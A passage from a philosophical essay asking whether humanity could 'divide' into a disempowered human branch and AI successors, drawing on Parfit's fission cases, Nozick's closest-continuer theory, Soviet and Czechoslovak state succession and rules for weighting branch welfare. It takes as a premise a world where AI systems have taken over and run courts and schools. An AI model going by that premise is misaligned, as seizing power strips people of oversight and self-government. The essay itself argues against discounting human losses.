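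Nozick also applied the theory to a group of people. In the 1930s the Nazis drove the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, out of Austria and Germany. Noonan's *Against the Closest Continuer Theory* retells Nozick's imaginary sequel. Three of the Circle's twenty members reach Istanbul and keep meeting there through the war. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead, and announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others had reached the United States and kept meeting there. The three happily concede that the Americans are the Vienna Circle and that they are its Istanbul offshoot.

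Nothing about the Istanbul group changed in 1945, so on Nozick's view whether it was the Vienna Circle depended on what had happened in America. Noonan rejects this because he holds that whether one thing is the same as another cannot depend on a third. He also points out that Nozick's theory has an odd consequence. The Vienna Circle would have travelled to Istanbul if the Americans had died, but it travelled to the United States because they lived, even though the two groups had no members in common. Noonan prefers to say that the Istanbul group claimed a title in 1943 and turned out to be wrong. If Noonan is right, a dispute between humans and AI successors over which of them is humanity would also be about a title, and settling it would not change what either group was.

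All twelve survivors in the story had been members in Vienna. Suppose instead that the nine Americans were students who had read the Circle's journal but had never met any of its members. The three in Istanbul could reasonably refuse to give up the name, no matter how many students there were or how good their philosophy was. AI successors that learned from human records would be in much the same position as these students, unless they had also taken over the institutions.

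The students' position might improve with time, because once all the original members were dead, both groups would consist entirely of people who had learned from others. Nozick described several ways of tracing a thing through changes like this. One is to go step by step, identifying at each moment the closest continuer of whatever came just before. If humans are the closest continuers of present humanity in the first generation, their descendants would then probably still count as humanity even if they changed a great deal. Another method is to ask at each moment what most closely continues the original. AI systems could then come to count as humanity if they had kept today's science and music alive after the human branch had forgotten them.

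### How equal the branches need to be

In Parfit's My Division, the two branches are almost exactly alike. The fission argument might seem not to apply to humanity if its division is uneven, with the human branch clearly continuing the original and the AI branch only an offshoot.

Parfit used the similarity between Lefty and Righty to rule out the answer that he survives as just one of them. The rest of his argument does not require that similarity, as Nozick's half-brain cases show. Suppose surgeons move half of a man's brain into a new body and leave the other half in his old body, which goes on as usual. Both of the resulting people are psychologically continuous with him. Nozick was inclined to say that the one in the old body is the original man, but he hesitated because a continuer may need to be clearly closer to the original than its rivals are.

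If Nozick's first inclination is right, the person in the new body is someone else. But if the old body had died on the operating table, the person in the new body would have been the original man, who would have survived as he does in an ordinary brain transplant. His relation to that person is the same in itself either way. So Parfit's argument works in this case of budding, and implies that the relation contains everything that matters in survival even though the man is still alive in his old body.

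The argument therefore works only if the bud passes the lone-survivor test. The person in the new body passes it, but the daughter who takes over her mother's firm does not, even though an original remains in both cases. If AI successors are like the person in the new body, present people might have the same kind of reason to care about both branches. If they are like the daughter, present people might be proud of them and wish them well, but humanity would not survive through the AI branch.

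Nozick would give the inequality more weight. He agreed with Parfit that nobody facing an equal division should treat it as death, or pay a lot of money to have one of the resulting people eliminated. But he thought that when there is a single closest continuer, one's special concern goes to that person, and other continuers get concern only in proportion to how close they are. By this reasoning, present people should reserve their special concern for the human branch if it were even slightly closer to them than the AI branch.

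It is hard to see why the AI branch should lose the special concern it would have received in a tie only because the human branch is slightly closer. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, reports that Nozick compared his attitude to seeing the world through "Platonic glasses", which show each thing as the ideal it falls short of. Parfit replied that looking at things this way might be practically rational if it was more satisfying, but that it was theoretically irrational because it meant reacting to the world as one would like it to be. Cooper defends Nozick by arguing that what a belief symbolises to the person who holds it can help to make the belief rational. That might justify someone in seeing himself in two equal branches, but it does less to justify a sharp drop in concern for a branch that has just missed a tie.

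### Who "humanity" refers to

The lone-survivor test asks whether humanity could survive as AI systems alone, so the answer depends on who humanity is. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, begins with a dictionary definition, according to which humanity is all living human beings. This excludes AI systems immediately, but it also excludes any species that humans evolve into. (Definitions based on what people value in humanity raise separate questions.)

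*Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (Sauchelli, 2025) starts instead from theories of what each of us is. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism. Sauchelli asks what an animalist should say if environmental damage led our descendants to evolve into a new species that still spoke some human languages and enjoyed human art. Since many people would not call this extinction, an animalist might widen "us" to include other biological organisms with the right relation to *Homo sapiens*. Even this wider version excludes non-biological AI systems.

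The wider version also faces an objection. Suppose the environment became so harsh that people could keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. Even if this succeeded for everyone, the animalist would have to call it human extinction. Sauchelli suspects many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and suggests they would do better to adopt a psychological approach.

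On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, so whether an AI system could be one of us depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, an ordinary AI system could not be one of us. Functionalists define mental states by the role they play, whatever they are made of. On their view, AI systems with the right mental lives might count, "perhaps as our exceptionally gifted brethren". Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, because he is not convinced that human-like consciousness is possible in digital form.

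If humans and AI successors both claimed to be humanity, an animalist would say that only the humans were right, so there would be no fission, however much the AI systems had inherited. A functionalist might accept both groups as part of "us", but that alone suggests one larger humanity with two kinds of member, not two branches. The functionalist view also seems too broad, since it might include conscious aliens who have memories and plans but no connection to human history.

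Sauchelli takes "we" to mean the sum of individual people, not a structured social object. We can use a theory of what each individual is to determine who could belong to humanity, but a fission of humanity concerns how a whole civilisation continues, including the laws and projects that belong to no one in particular.

In the doctoral thesis *On the Survival of Humanity* (2021), Jane Loo argues that existing accounts of group identity cannot determine who humanity is, partly because they ignore how members see the matter. On Loo's desire-first account, what makes a group the same group, at one time and over time, depends partly on the desires of its putative members, the people who would be members if the group is what they take it to be. Loo concludes that humanity could survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens* if this account is right for humanity and people have the right desires about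 what would count as humanity's survival.

An advantage of the account is that people do seem to settle some questions about groups this way. The Istanbul philosophers' willingness to be an offshoot, for example, is part of what makes the Americans' claim so easy to accept. But suppose the human branch wants humanity to consist of biological humans only, and the AI branch wants to belong. If the desires of everyone who might be a member count, the AI systems could win by outnumbering the humans. If only the desires of people alive now count, the AI systems have no say, and people alive now disagree with one another. Loo claims only to offer a procedure for reaching an answer given "our" desires. When the dispute is over who "we" are, it is unclear whose desires the procedure should start from.

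A further problem is that a company that trains AI systems can influence whether they want to count as human successors. On a desire-first account, changing how it trained its products might then let the company help decide whether humanity had survived. Upbringing also shapes people's desires about which groups they belong to, but no parent or school has had that much control over an entire branch of humanity.

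Similar accounts exist for individual people. In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller survey views on which being the same person depends partly on desires, behaviour and conventions, and they separate private attitudes from public ones. Miller's *Assessor Relative Conativism* discusses a version on which the attitudes of whoever is making the judgement can matter. If that held for groups, humans could be right by their own standards that humanity had not survived in the AI branch, while AI systems could be right by theirs that it had. *Surviving, to Some Degree* combines a desire-first approach with the idea that survival comes in degrees, which suggests that humanity might survive more fully in one branch than in the other, though neither idea would settle how the two groups should live together.

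### The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia

International law has rules for when states break up. A continuing state is legally the same state as before, even if it has lost territory or changed its name. A successor state is a new one that takes over some of the rights and duties of a state that has ended or given up territory.

The leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union on 8 December 1991. According to the United Nations' *Russian Federation*, Russian president Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General on 24 December that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's UN membership, including its Security Council seat, with the support of the 11 member countries of the Commonwealth of Independent States. The UN accepted this "without meaningful debate", according to the American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union's permanent seat end up in the hands*.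 Russia sent a similar note to the International Atomic Energy Agency, asking it to use the name "The Russian Federation" in place of the Soviet Union's. The note is reproduced in the IAEA's *Note To the Director General From the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*.

Czechoslovakia, by contrast, notified the United Nations that it would cease to exist on 31 December 1992 and that both its republics would apply for membership as successor states, according to the UN's *Czechoslovakia and Successor States*. The UN admitted them on 19 January 1993. The federation also told CERN, the European physics laboratory, that both republics would take on all its obligations there, in a letter that appears in CERN's *The Czech and Slovak Federal Republic ceases to exist*. Each republic still had to join CERN as a new member.

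Legally, the Soviet case was budding, with Russia as the original, and the Czechoslovak case was fission. The facts about the successor states do not explain the difference well. Russia had about half of the Soviet population, while the Czech Republic had about two-thirds of Czechoslovakia's, along with its capital. By population, the Czechs had the better claim to be the closest continuer. Diplomacy explains more of it, because the Soviet Union had a permanent Security Council seat with a veto, which several states could not share, and the Council's Western members were relieved to have an easy solution.

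People still dispute the Soviet settlement. European Pravda's *What Should Ukraine Do to Remove Russia from UN* (2022) argues that Russia's claim to the seat is void because Russia never went through the admission procedure. In 2025 an adviser to the Russian president said that the Soviet Union "still exists in some legal sense", a view that Meduza's *Spoiler the USSR is still dead* (2025) calls fringe. Yeltsin had warned parliament that restoring the Soviet Union would deprive Russia of its "legal continuity" and threaten international arrangements, as RFE/RL's *Yeltsin asserts 'Legal Continuity' for Russia* reports.

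Rules on state succession can settle in great detail who takes the old state's seats in international organizations, who owes its debts, who owns its embassies and which of its treaties still bind. For example, the Czech Republic kept a reservation that Czechoslovakia had made to a treaty on diplomatic missions, as recorded in the United Nations' *Convention on Special Missions* (1993). But these rules do not measure how closely a new state is connected to the old one. The Czech parliament announced a new successor state and invoked a thousand years of Czech statehood in the same proclamation, which the United Nations (1993) circulated.

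The rules also don't determine whose losses matter. In 1991, an engineer in Kyiv was as much a Soviet citizen as one in Moscow. When Russia took over the Soviet UN seat, it became the legal continuation of the state both engineers had lived in, but that did not make it matter less if the Kyiv engineer lost her savings.

In both break-ups, other states could accept or reject the claimants' descriptions of themselves. If humans and AI successors both claimed to be humanity, no outside body could recognise either or both. Courts would have to decide any legal rights attached to the name, and in the world described at the outset, AI systems run the courts.

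## Decline on one branch while the other continues

Both people in My Division come out of the operation healthy. Parfit also imagined a division that leaves one of the two about to die, and claimed that even the dying man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival. Humans who lost their power while AI successors flourished would have more in common with this man than with Lefty or Righty, because he stays in his old body while someone made from a record of him does well elsewhere.

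### The Branch-Line Case

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a selection from *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines, in the first person, that he has often travelled to Mars by Teletransporter. He presses a green button, and a scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars receives the record by radio and builds an exact copy of him, his Replica, out of new matter. After his first trip, even the cut on his lip from that morning's shave was still there.

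One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars by intercom. Then a man in a white coat tells him that the new scanner seems to damage people's hearts. He will be quite healthy on Mars, but on Earth he must expect his heart to fail within a few days.

The Replica tries to console the dying man by telling him that he loves the man's wife and that together they will bring up the children. He will also finish the man's book, since he has all the drafts and intentions. The dying man recently offered a dying friend the same kind of comfort, and now discovers how little it helps. He admits that the Replica can finish the book as well as he could. But when the dying man pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing. The Replica will also feel nothing when the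 heart attack comes, and will live for another forty years. Parfit called this the Branch-Line Case because the dying man is on a branch line that soon ends, while the Replica continues along the main line.

Most people would think the dying man's prospect nearly as bad as ordinary death. In *A Response*, Parfit said that someone who shares his view of personal identity should call it "about as good as ordinary survival", though he found this hard to believe. He added the converse, that ordinary survival is no better than destruction and replication. The dying man fears that nobody on Mars will be him in some specially deep way. In Parfit's view, nobody who wakes up in their own bed tomorrow will be the same person in that way either, so part of the dying man's consolation is that other people have less than he supposed.

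### Why the overlap has to be short

The Replica is psychologically continuous with the man who pressed the button that morning, but not with the dying man as he is now. Parfit used two comparisons to argue that this makes little difference.

One of Parfit's comparisons was with sleeping pills, which he had taken himself, that wipe out memory of the last half-hour before sleep. Someone who makes a decision during that half-hour won't remember it the next day, so he has to write himself a letter as if to another person. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor. Hardly anyone would think that a person who takes the pill dies at bedtime.

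The pill case involves no overlap, because the forgotten half-hour ends before morning. To address overlap, Parfit used the exam in which he imagined dividing his mind for ten minutes. While working on one calculation, he can learn about the other only by looking at what his other hand writes. The dying man is in a similar position when he talks to his Replica by intercom, so he can think of the Replica's thoughts as a second stream of his own, "if it helps".

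Both comparisons differ from the dying man's case. After the exam, the two streams reunite and Parfit remembers both, whereas nobody will ever remember the dying man's last days. Nobody remembers the half-hour after the pill either, but the person who wakes up has the same brain. The dying man will have neither a later memory of his last days nor a surviving brain. Each comparison preserves at least one of these, so it is not obvious that they show he can do without both.

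Parfit concluded that the dying man's relation to the Replica contains "almost everything that matters", but he did not think this would be true if the overlap were long. If the Replica had come into existence forty years earlier and lived his own life since, the relation would still be better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". The consolation therefore depends on the dying man having had few experiences that the Replica lacks. Everything about his mind also exists on Mars except a few days of experiences and whatever he decided or felt in them.

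### Three days, thirty years and three generations

Suppose all 400 people on an island use the new scanner. Their Replicas start a town on Mars, and the town does well. The scanner does not damage the islanders' hearts, and they go home. Later, an illness that will kill everyone on the island reaches it.

If the islanders die on the Thursday, they will have lived three days that their Replicas on Mars did not share. In that time a couple have decided to marry, a carpenter has worked out how to mend a boat, and an old man has forgiven his brother. They can tell their Replicas this by intercom, and the Replicas will understand at once because they know the couple, the boat and the brother. Even a baby born on the Tuesday has a counterpart, since the scanner copied her mother while she was pregnant. If Parfit is right, the islanders would lose very little of what matters in survival by dying.

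If a woman is scanned at twenty and the illness comes thirty years later, she may have a husband she met at twenty-six, a trade she learned at thirty and a son of twenty-two. Parfit's Replica could promise to care for the dying man's children because he loved them too. This woman's Replica would never have met her son, and might have a family of her own. Both women would also have forgotten things and changed their minds over the thirty years, so they would have less in common than they did on the day of the scan.

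To see how the distance doubles, suppose each woman loses 2 per cent of her remaining links to the Monday every year, and that the links one loses are independent of the links the other loses. After *t* years, each has kept 0.98ᵗ of the links, and the share that both have kept is 0.98²ᵗ. After three days, this shared portion is more than 99.9 per cent. After thirty years, each woman has kept about 55 per cent, but they have only about 30 per cent in common. The real overlap would probably be higher, because both women would tend to remember what had mattered most to them.

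By then many of the islanders were born after the scan, and most of these have no Replica. The length of the overlap doesn't change this. A child conceived a week after the scan would have had no Replica on Mars even if the illness had come within a year.

After three generations, almost nobody who used the scanner is alive on either planet. The islanders have their own memories, marriages and friendships, and ninety years of jokes, boat designs and quarrels that never reached Mars. People in both places still speak the old language and sing some of the same songs. If the illness comes now, part of the islanders' inherited culture will survive on Mars, but nobody there will be a continuation of any islander who dies.

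The example makes it easier to accept that people on a declining branch could take comfort in the other branch, because each of the original islanders had an exact copy. AI successors that learned from human records would not start out as copies of anyone.

### Back up one line and down the other

Before he pressed the button, the man could look forward to forty years on Mars. Afterwards, Parfit wrote, he has to direct his concern backwards up the branch line to that morning, then forward down the main line. Parfit admitted that this would be difficult and that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe.

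In a note to his 1971 paper, Parfit stated that a chain of continuity must run in one direction of time. He later illustrated this with a family tree of women who reproduce by dividing. Eve is the first, and Quarta and Septima descend from her on different sides of the tree. Each is continuous with Eve, but they are not continuous with each other, because continuity is transitive only along a path that runs all the way up or all the way down the tree.

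Parfit needed continuity to be transitive in only one direction in time so that he could tell when a person has divided. Brueckner had suggested that two stages belong to the same person only if no third stage is continuous with one of them but not the other. In a division, Lefty is continuous with the original person but not with Righty, so the original and Righty do not count as one person. If Lefty and Righty were continuous with each other, this test would not detect the division. Brueckner thought Parfit's definition had this result, and Parfit gave the one-direction rule in reply.

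The same rule implies that the dying man is not continuous with his Replica, because a chain between them would have to run back to the morning of the scan and then forward. Gustafsson points out that Parfit's verdict on the Branch-Line Case relies on the kind of chain that Parfit's definition excludes. He also finds it "somewhat arbitrary" to hold that the dying man has what matters when the overlap is short but not when it is long.

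Parfit could reply that he needs no cut-off, because what the two men share declines gradually, as it does for the islanders. This would answer the charge of arbitrariness but would also change the consolation. The dying man would be taking comfort in someone else having nearly all the same memories, loves and plans, which could be true even if he had no future of his own to look forward to.

*Fission and the Fear of Death* (2026) says that he has none. It proposes testing survival by asking what would happen if someone altered the earlier person's mind. Rewriting one of the man's memories before the scan would have changed the Replica's memory too, but rewriting it after the scan would not. By this test, the Replica continues the man who pressed the button but not the man left on Earth, whose dread of ceasing to exist is justified. The paper presents this as a correction to Parfit, but Parfit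 agreed that the Replica is continuous only with the man as he was that morning, and he and the paper disagree about how much this matters.

The sleeping pill case poses a difficulty for the proposed test. Rewriting a memory from the lost half-hour would make no difference the next morning, yet it would be silly for the person to dread falling asleep. A defender of the test could reply that changes to his beliefs or character during that half-hour would still be there when he woke. That is true because he still has the same brain, but Gustafsson argues that no account based on psychological continuity is plausible unless it requires the same brain.

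### Seibt's objection

Johanna Seibt, in *Fission, sameness, and survival*, argues that Parfit's own definitions make relation R hold across branches as well as along them. Lefty would then survive both in his own later life and in Righty's. Seibt calls this "interbranch survival".

The rule about the direction of time may not be enough to keep relation R from crossing between branches, because R includes direct connectedness as well as chains of continuity, and Parfit allowed it to have any cause. In Gustafsson's example, Lefty has many beliefs that Righty will still have years later. If a lasting belief is a psychological connection whatever its cause, these shared beliefs might connect Lefty to the older Righty. Parfit could require that the later belief depend on the earlier one, although Gustafsson reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan told him Parfit preferred not to. Even that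 requirement might let in too much. If Lefty published a philosophy paper that converted Righty to Lefty's most fundamental beliefs, Righty's beliefs would depend on Lefty's, but this would hardly give Lefty a reason to care about Righty's old age as his own.

Seibt concludes that either Parfit's account of personal identity is circular, or relation R does not capture what people ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of a person "branching" is empty. The account would be circular if, for example, Parfit excluded the connections between Lefty and Righty because they are different people. If he counted those connections, he would have to say that one of them survives in the other, even though the two can talk by telephone.

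If Seibt is right, the dying man would have relation R to his Replica without having to trace it back through the morning, which might seem to make him easier to console. But the islanders' Replicas would also continue them after thirty years, as long as enough of their beliefs still matched. Parfit did not want to say anything like that about long overlaps, and it would be better to restrict relation R than to accept it. Parfit's argument about My Division would not be affected, at least in its 1993 form, because its premises do not mention relation R. Seibt also thinks much of the argument's significance remains, although in her view it separates sameness from numerical identity, not survival from identity.

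If Relation R gave humans reason to regard an AI successor's future as their own, it would give AI successors the same reason to regard human losses as their own. People hoping to find consolation in the AI branch's success might overlook that the humans' decline would then be a misfortune for the AI branch too.

### People alive at the split

People on a disempowered human branch could live for decades rather than days. Someone who was thirty when AI systems took over might live another sixty years, longer than the forty-year overlap that Parfit thought too long. She would have no Replica, so even on the first day she could not direct her concern back to the split and then forward into an AI system's life.

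Parfit distinguished two kinds of concern people have about their own future. Direct concern includes the dread of pain and death. Derivative concern comes from caring about other things, as when someone wants to stay active to achieve an ambition or protect her family. The Replica's promises about the wife, the children and the book all address derivative concerns, and AI successors could address some of these too. A malaria researcher who wants the disease gone has reason to be glad if AI systems eliminate it.

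But the dying man could not have finished his book anyway, while the researcher may have thirty working years left and no use for them. Hearing that others will carry on your work is less comforting when you are still there to do it. Any comfort it does give doesn't depend on fission, because a dying scientist can get the same comfort from her students.

The AI branch might also lack some human features that she would be glad to see disappear. Parfit held that the value of a relation to a future person depends on that person's features as well as on the degree of connectedness. He imagined hypnosis that rid him of his laziness, untidiness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all memory of a wretched life, and thought this could be well worth the loss of connectedness. Someone who hated human cruelty might similarly welcome successors without it. But Parfit's example is about changes to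 himself, and her successors' lack of cruelty would leave her just as cruel or kind as before.

David Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, considered a case like Parfit's, in which one person dies soon after a division and the other lives for many years. He was replying to Parfit's objection that the one who dies early survives only through "the wrong person". Lewis counts two people even before the division, but they share every thought then, so neither can want only his own survival. They can share a weak wish, "Let at least one of us survive", or a strong wish that both survive. Lewis thought the weak wish was the important one. If the strong wish were the important one, even the person who lived for decades would lack what matters in survival, which seems absurd.

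Lewis tested this with a kind of insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time, and if you die in an accident, it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this policy mainly has the weak wish.

People alive now might have a weak wish about humanity, that at least one branch should go on. A flourishing AI branch would satisfy this wish if humanity could survive through that branch alone. But Lewis's reason for thinking that nobody can favour one branch does not apply to people alive now. A woman alive today shares no thoughts with a future AI system and knows that she and her children will be in the human branch, so she can want that branch in particular to do well. In the comfortable world described at the outset, both branches survive, so even the strong wish comes true.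 Humans in that world have lost influence, but neither of Lewis's wishes is about influence.

A defender of the AI branch could instead use Parfit's reversal. People alive today will not be psychologically continuous with their great-grandchildren, so they would not survive through them even if nobody ever built AI. Parfit also argued that it cannot be irrational to care less about one's further future when one is less strongly connected to it. Relation R therefore gives people alive at the split no more reason for special concern about humans a century later than about AI systems a century later. This seems correct, but it weakens the claims of both branches equally. Most people who care about their great-grandchildren care about them as family and do not expect to live on in them.

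### People born later

A woman born forty years after the split cannot take even the first step Parfit recommended to the dying man, because her life does not go back to before the branches separated. Her parents passed on a language and many of their beliefs, but she does not remember living their lives. She is in the same position as the child the islanders conceived after the scan. She never had this kind of consolation, whereas people alive at the split may have some, though it weakens over the years.

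She would still share things such as arithmetic, a language and a knowledge of history with the AI systems around her. Parfit considered connections like these when he discussed Quinquagesima, the fiftieth person in Eve's family tree. Quinquagesima inherits from Eve knowledge of many facts and general abilities, such as how to speak and swim, but none of the features that distinguished Eve from everyone else. Parfit held that connectedness matters as well as continuity, so Eve's relation to Quinquagesima lacks something that her relation to her immediate successors had. The later-born woman's relation to the AI systems lacks even more, because no chain of continuity running in one direction links her to them.

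The human branch as a whole does reach back to the split. One could say that human civilisation in its third generation has the same relation to the AI branch as the dying man has to his Replica, with a longer overlap. The arts and sciences that both branches took from present humanity might still connect them. But only the individual people in a civilisation can worry about what will become of them, and each has an ordinary future of her own, to which she is as strongly connected as anyone is today. Whether the AI branch's success could make her losses count for less and what she could claim from it are two separate questions.

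*Fission and the Fear of Death* argues that a person about to enter the scanner should prefer it to destroy him at once, because otherwise someone continuous with him will spend his last days in dread. The paper recommends keeping such "dead-end" branches to a minimum. This reasoning does not show that it would be better for AI successors to replace humans quickly than for a human branch to linger without power. The dying man's branch contains only a few days, which the paper supposes are terrible, while a disempowered human branch could last for centuries and contain billions of people, many of whom might be glad to be alive.

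## Whether one branch's success lowers the weight of the other

Someone might think that what happens to a disempowered human branch matters less if humanity's sciences, languages and projects are safe with the AI branch than it would if the humans were all that humanity had left. Similarly, the burning of a novelist's manuscript matters less if her sister has another copy, because the novel survives.

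### One good continuation is enough

The argument has five steps:

1. One good continuation gives a person everything that matters in survival.
2. The same is true of humanity.
3. The AI branch is a good continuation of humanity.
4. So humanity has everything that matters in its survival, whatever happens to the human branch.
5. So a loss on the human branch matters less than it would if there were no AI branch.

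Parfit's operation on half a brain supports step 1, because the patient survives even if the surgeons destroy the other half. Steps 2 and 3 depend on the AI branch passing the lone-survivor test. If it does, step 4 follows. Step 5 is appealing because of cases like the manuscript, where a second copy makes the loss of the first less serious.

The manuscript matters because of the novel in it, and either copy preserves the novel. Some things in a civilisation matter in the same way. If humans forgot how to prove Pythagoras's theorem while AI systems remembered, the world would have lost little. But the people on the human branch matter apart from anything they preserve. If one of them loses her say in how her town is run, it does not help her that AI systems elsewhere govern their own affairs well.

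Having two branches makes humanity safer, since it would survive if one died out. But in the comfortable world described at the outset, neither branch is dying out. Humanity would have survived there through the powerless humans alone, so it has not needed the AI branch as a backup.

The argument also has implausible implications. If the AI branch makes the human branch surplus, then the human branch makes the AI branch surplus too, since both are good continuations. The suffering of AI systems would then matter less if the human branch were contented. With a thousand branches, each would have 999 others making it surplus, and perhaps nobody's losses would matter much.

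### The intrinsicness principle in both directions

Anyone who argues that one continuation is enough must assume that the AI branch keeps its link to present humanity even though humans are still around. People usually defend this assumption with the intrinsicness principle, the principle that a third party cannot affect whether a relation contains what matters. Parfit relied on it when he argued that Righty's survival takes nothing away from the original person's relation to Lefty.

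The principle applies to both branches. If humanity would survive in a future with AI successors and no humans, adding a human branch cannot weaken the AI branch's link to the past. Humanity would certainly survive in a future with humans and no AI successors, so adding an AI branch cannot weaken the human branch's link either. Anyone who relies on the principle to defend the AI branch must accept that it also protects the human branch.

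Rejecting the principle would not help them much. Nozick's closest-continuer theory allows a branch to lose its claim to a rival with a stronger one, but the AI branch is more likely to be the loser. Noonan, building on work by Olson, thinks that Parfit's argument fails because it doesn't fit Parfit's own view of what exists. *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario?* (Muñoz-Corcuera, 2024) replies to him. If Noonan is right, people who hope for consolation from the AI branch lose their main argument for it.

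Under the principle, one branch can still damage the other. If AI systems ran every school, they might raise humans who knew almost nothing of present humanity's languages and history, and the human branch's link to the past would be weaker. The link would weaken because the humans themselves had changed. The AI branch's success would not have weakened it if the AI systems had left the schools alone.

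A defender of discounting can reply that the principle settles only whether a branch contains what matters, not how much its welfare counts. Each of two branches might contain what matters but count for half. Ruling this out requires a stronger principle. Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, accept the stronger principle that the value of having this relation to a future person depends only on the relation, one's own life and that person's future life. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, raises a similar issue about punishment. If a murderer divides, and another person's existence cannot change how much punishment someone deserves, both resulting people seem to deserve the full sentence.

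Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, discusses Ernest Sosa's objection that many important things in life depend on outside factors. A stamp, for example, is worth more once every other stamp like it has burned. Kowalczyk thinks that morally important things cannot depend on outside factors in the way personal identity would. He imagines that Derek, before dividing, makes a sacrifice to benefit Lefty, one of the two resulting people. Half of Derek's brain stays on Earth, the other half goes to Mars, and then Earth loses contact with Mars. If Derek survives only when exactly one of the resulting people does, someone might have to fly to Mars to find out whether he lived to enjoy the benefit.

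Discounting human losses when the AI branch does well would have equally odd results. If the AI branch had left for another star, a nurse on Earth would have to know how well it was doing to judge how much her patient's pain mattered.

### When one person suffers and the other thrives

Suppose criminals will torture Lefty for ten years after the operation, while Righty will have a long and happy life. Before the operation, the original person can pay the criminals to leave Lefty alone. If Righty's success lowers the weight of Lefty's suffering, the original person should be willing to pay less than if Lefty were the only survivor.

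It is hard to believe that one branch's success lowers the weight of the other. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a woman called Anna who can benefit Lefty by giving up some of her welfare before she divides. Thornley thinks Anna does not need to know whether Righty will exist to decide whether the sacrifice is worth it for her.

Righty's happy life doesn't make the torture any less bad, but the original person can still prefer the division to being a lone survivor who faces torture, because the division also gives him that happy life to look forward to. If that life is good enough, he might even prefer the division to dying.

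The price he should pay therefore distinguishes discounting from outweighing. A branch's weight is how much the value of the whole future changes when that branch's welfare changes by one unit. Adding a second branch discounts what happens in the first if it lowers the first branch's weight. If that weight stays the same but the second branch gains more than the first loses, the gain outweighs the loss.

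*Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (Noonan 2023) describes a case in which both people who result from a division face torture. Someone who cared only about what happened to him and believed that division would end his existence would choose to divide as an escape. But it would be irrational to think that he gained anything by having two people tortured instead of one. Noonan agrees, although he avoids Parfit's conclusion by following Lewis and counting two people from the start.

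As Gustafsson insists, Lefty has no reason after the operation to care about Righty's future as his own, so Righty's happiness is no consolation to him. A doctor who could rescue Lefty would also have no reason to hurry less because Righty was enjoying himself.

The humans in the comfortable world are not in agony, and someone might hold that agony always counts in full while smaller losses do not. So suppose Lefty will only lose his job. The original person would pay less to prevent this than to prevent torture, but the fact that Righty will keep his job gives him no obvious reason to lower the amount further.

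### Four rules for combining branches

Philosophers have proposed several rules for judging how good a division is for the person who divides. To apply them to humanity, let *h* be the welfare of the human branch and *a* the welfare of the AI branch, on a common scale where zero is neither good nor bad. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities, but invented figures can show how the rules differ.

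- **Sum:** the value of the future is *h* + *a*.
- **Average:** the value is (*h* + *a*) / 2.
- **Best branch only:** the value is *h* or *a*, whichever is larger.
- **Diminishing returns on the total:** the value rises with *h* + *a*, but more and more slowly. The square root of *h* + *a* is one example.

In future A, humans have a welfare level of 60 and AI systems have 100. In future B, humans have 20 and AI systems have 120. The table also includes a version of B in which AI systems have 150.

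| Rule | A (60, 100) | B (20, 120) | B with AI at 150 | Weight of human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 160 | 140 | 170 | 1 |
| Average | 80 | 70 | 85 | ½ |
| Best branch only | 100 | 120 | 150 | 0 while AI is ahead |
| Square root of total | 12.6 | 11.8 | 13.0 | Falls as the total rises |

By total welfare, A is better than the original B, but B is better if its AI figure is raised from 120 to 150. The humans' fall from 60 to 20 still counts in full, taking 40 off the total, but the AI branch's rise from 100 to 150 adds 50. Under the best-branch rule, B is better even at 120 because the human loss doesn't count at all, and B would still be better if human welfare fell to zero.

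Averaging welfare across two branches gives human welfare half the weight it would have if humans were the only branch. One more unit for humans raises the average by half a unit instead of a whole one. This happens whether the AI branch flourishes or is wretched. Averaging also halves the weight of AI welfare, so it always ranks futures with two branches in the same order as summing their welfare would.

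If total welfare has diminishing returns, the AI branch's success does lower the value of helping humans. Suppose value is the square root of total welfare. Raising human welfare from 20 to 60 then adds about 3.3 if there is no AI branch, about 1.6 if the AI branch has 120, and only 0.6 if it has 1,000. Helping AI systems becomes less valuable at the same rate, so this rule also ranks futures in the same order as the sum. Humans lose out only when someone compares their welfare with something outside the total, such as the welfare of wild animals or the keeping of a promise.

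Suppose the figures above are for each individual rather than for whole branches, and that there are a hundred AI systems for every human. The total for one human and a hundred AI systems is then 10,060 in A and 12,020 in B. B now has the higher total, even though AI systems have only 120 each. Every human still has full weight, but there are far more AI systems to benefit.

### What averaging costs

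Averaging can seem natural if one thinks of division as a lottery. Gustafsson and Kosonen describe a view on which dividing into Lefty and Righty is exactly as good as an even chance of becoming either. This view may appeal to someone about to divide who wonders which one he will wake up as. It suits humanity less well, because nobody alive now has an even chance of waking up as an AI system.

Thornley uses a case called Benign A-Fission to test the idea that each branch counts for half. The top row shows Anna's welfare before any division, and the other rows show welfare afterward.

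| | No Split | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | – | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | – | 10 | 60 |

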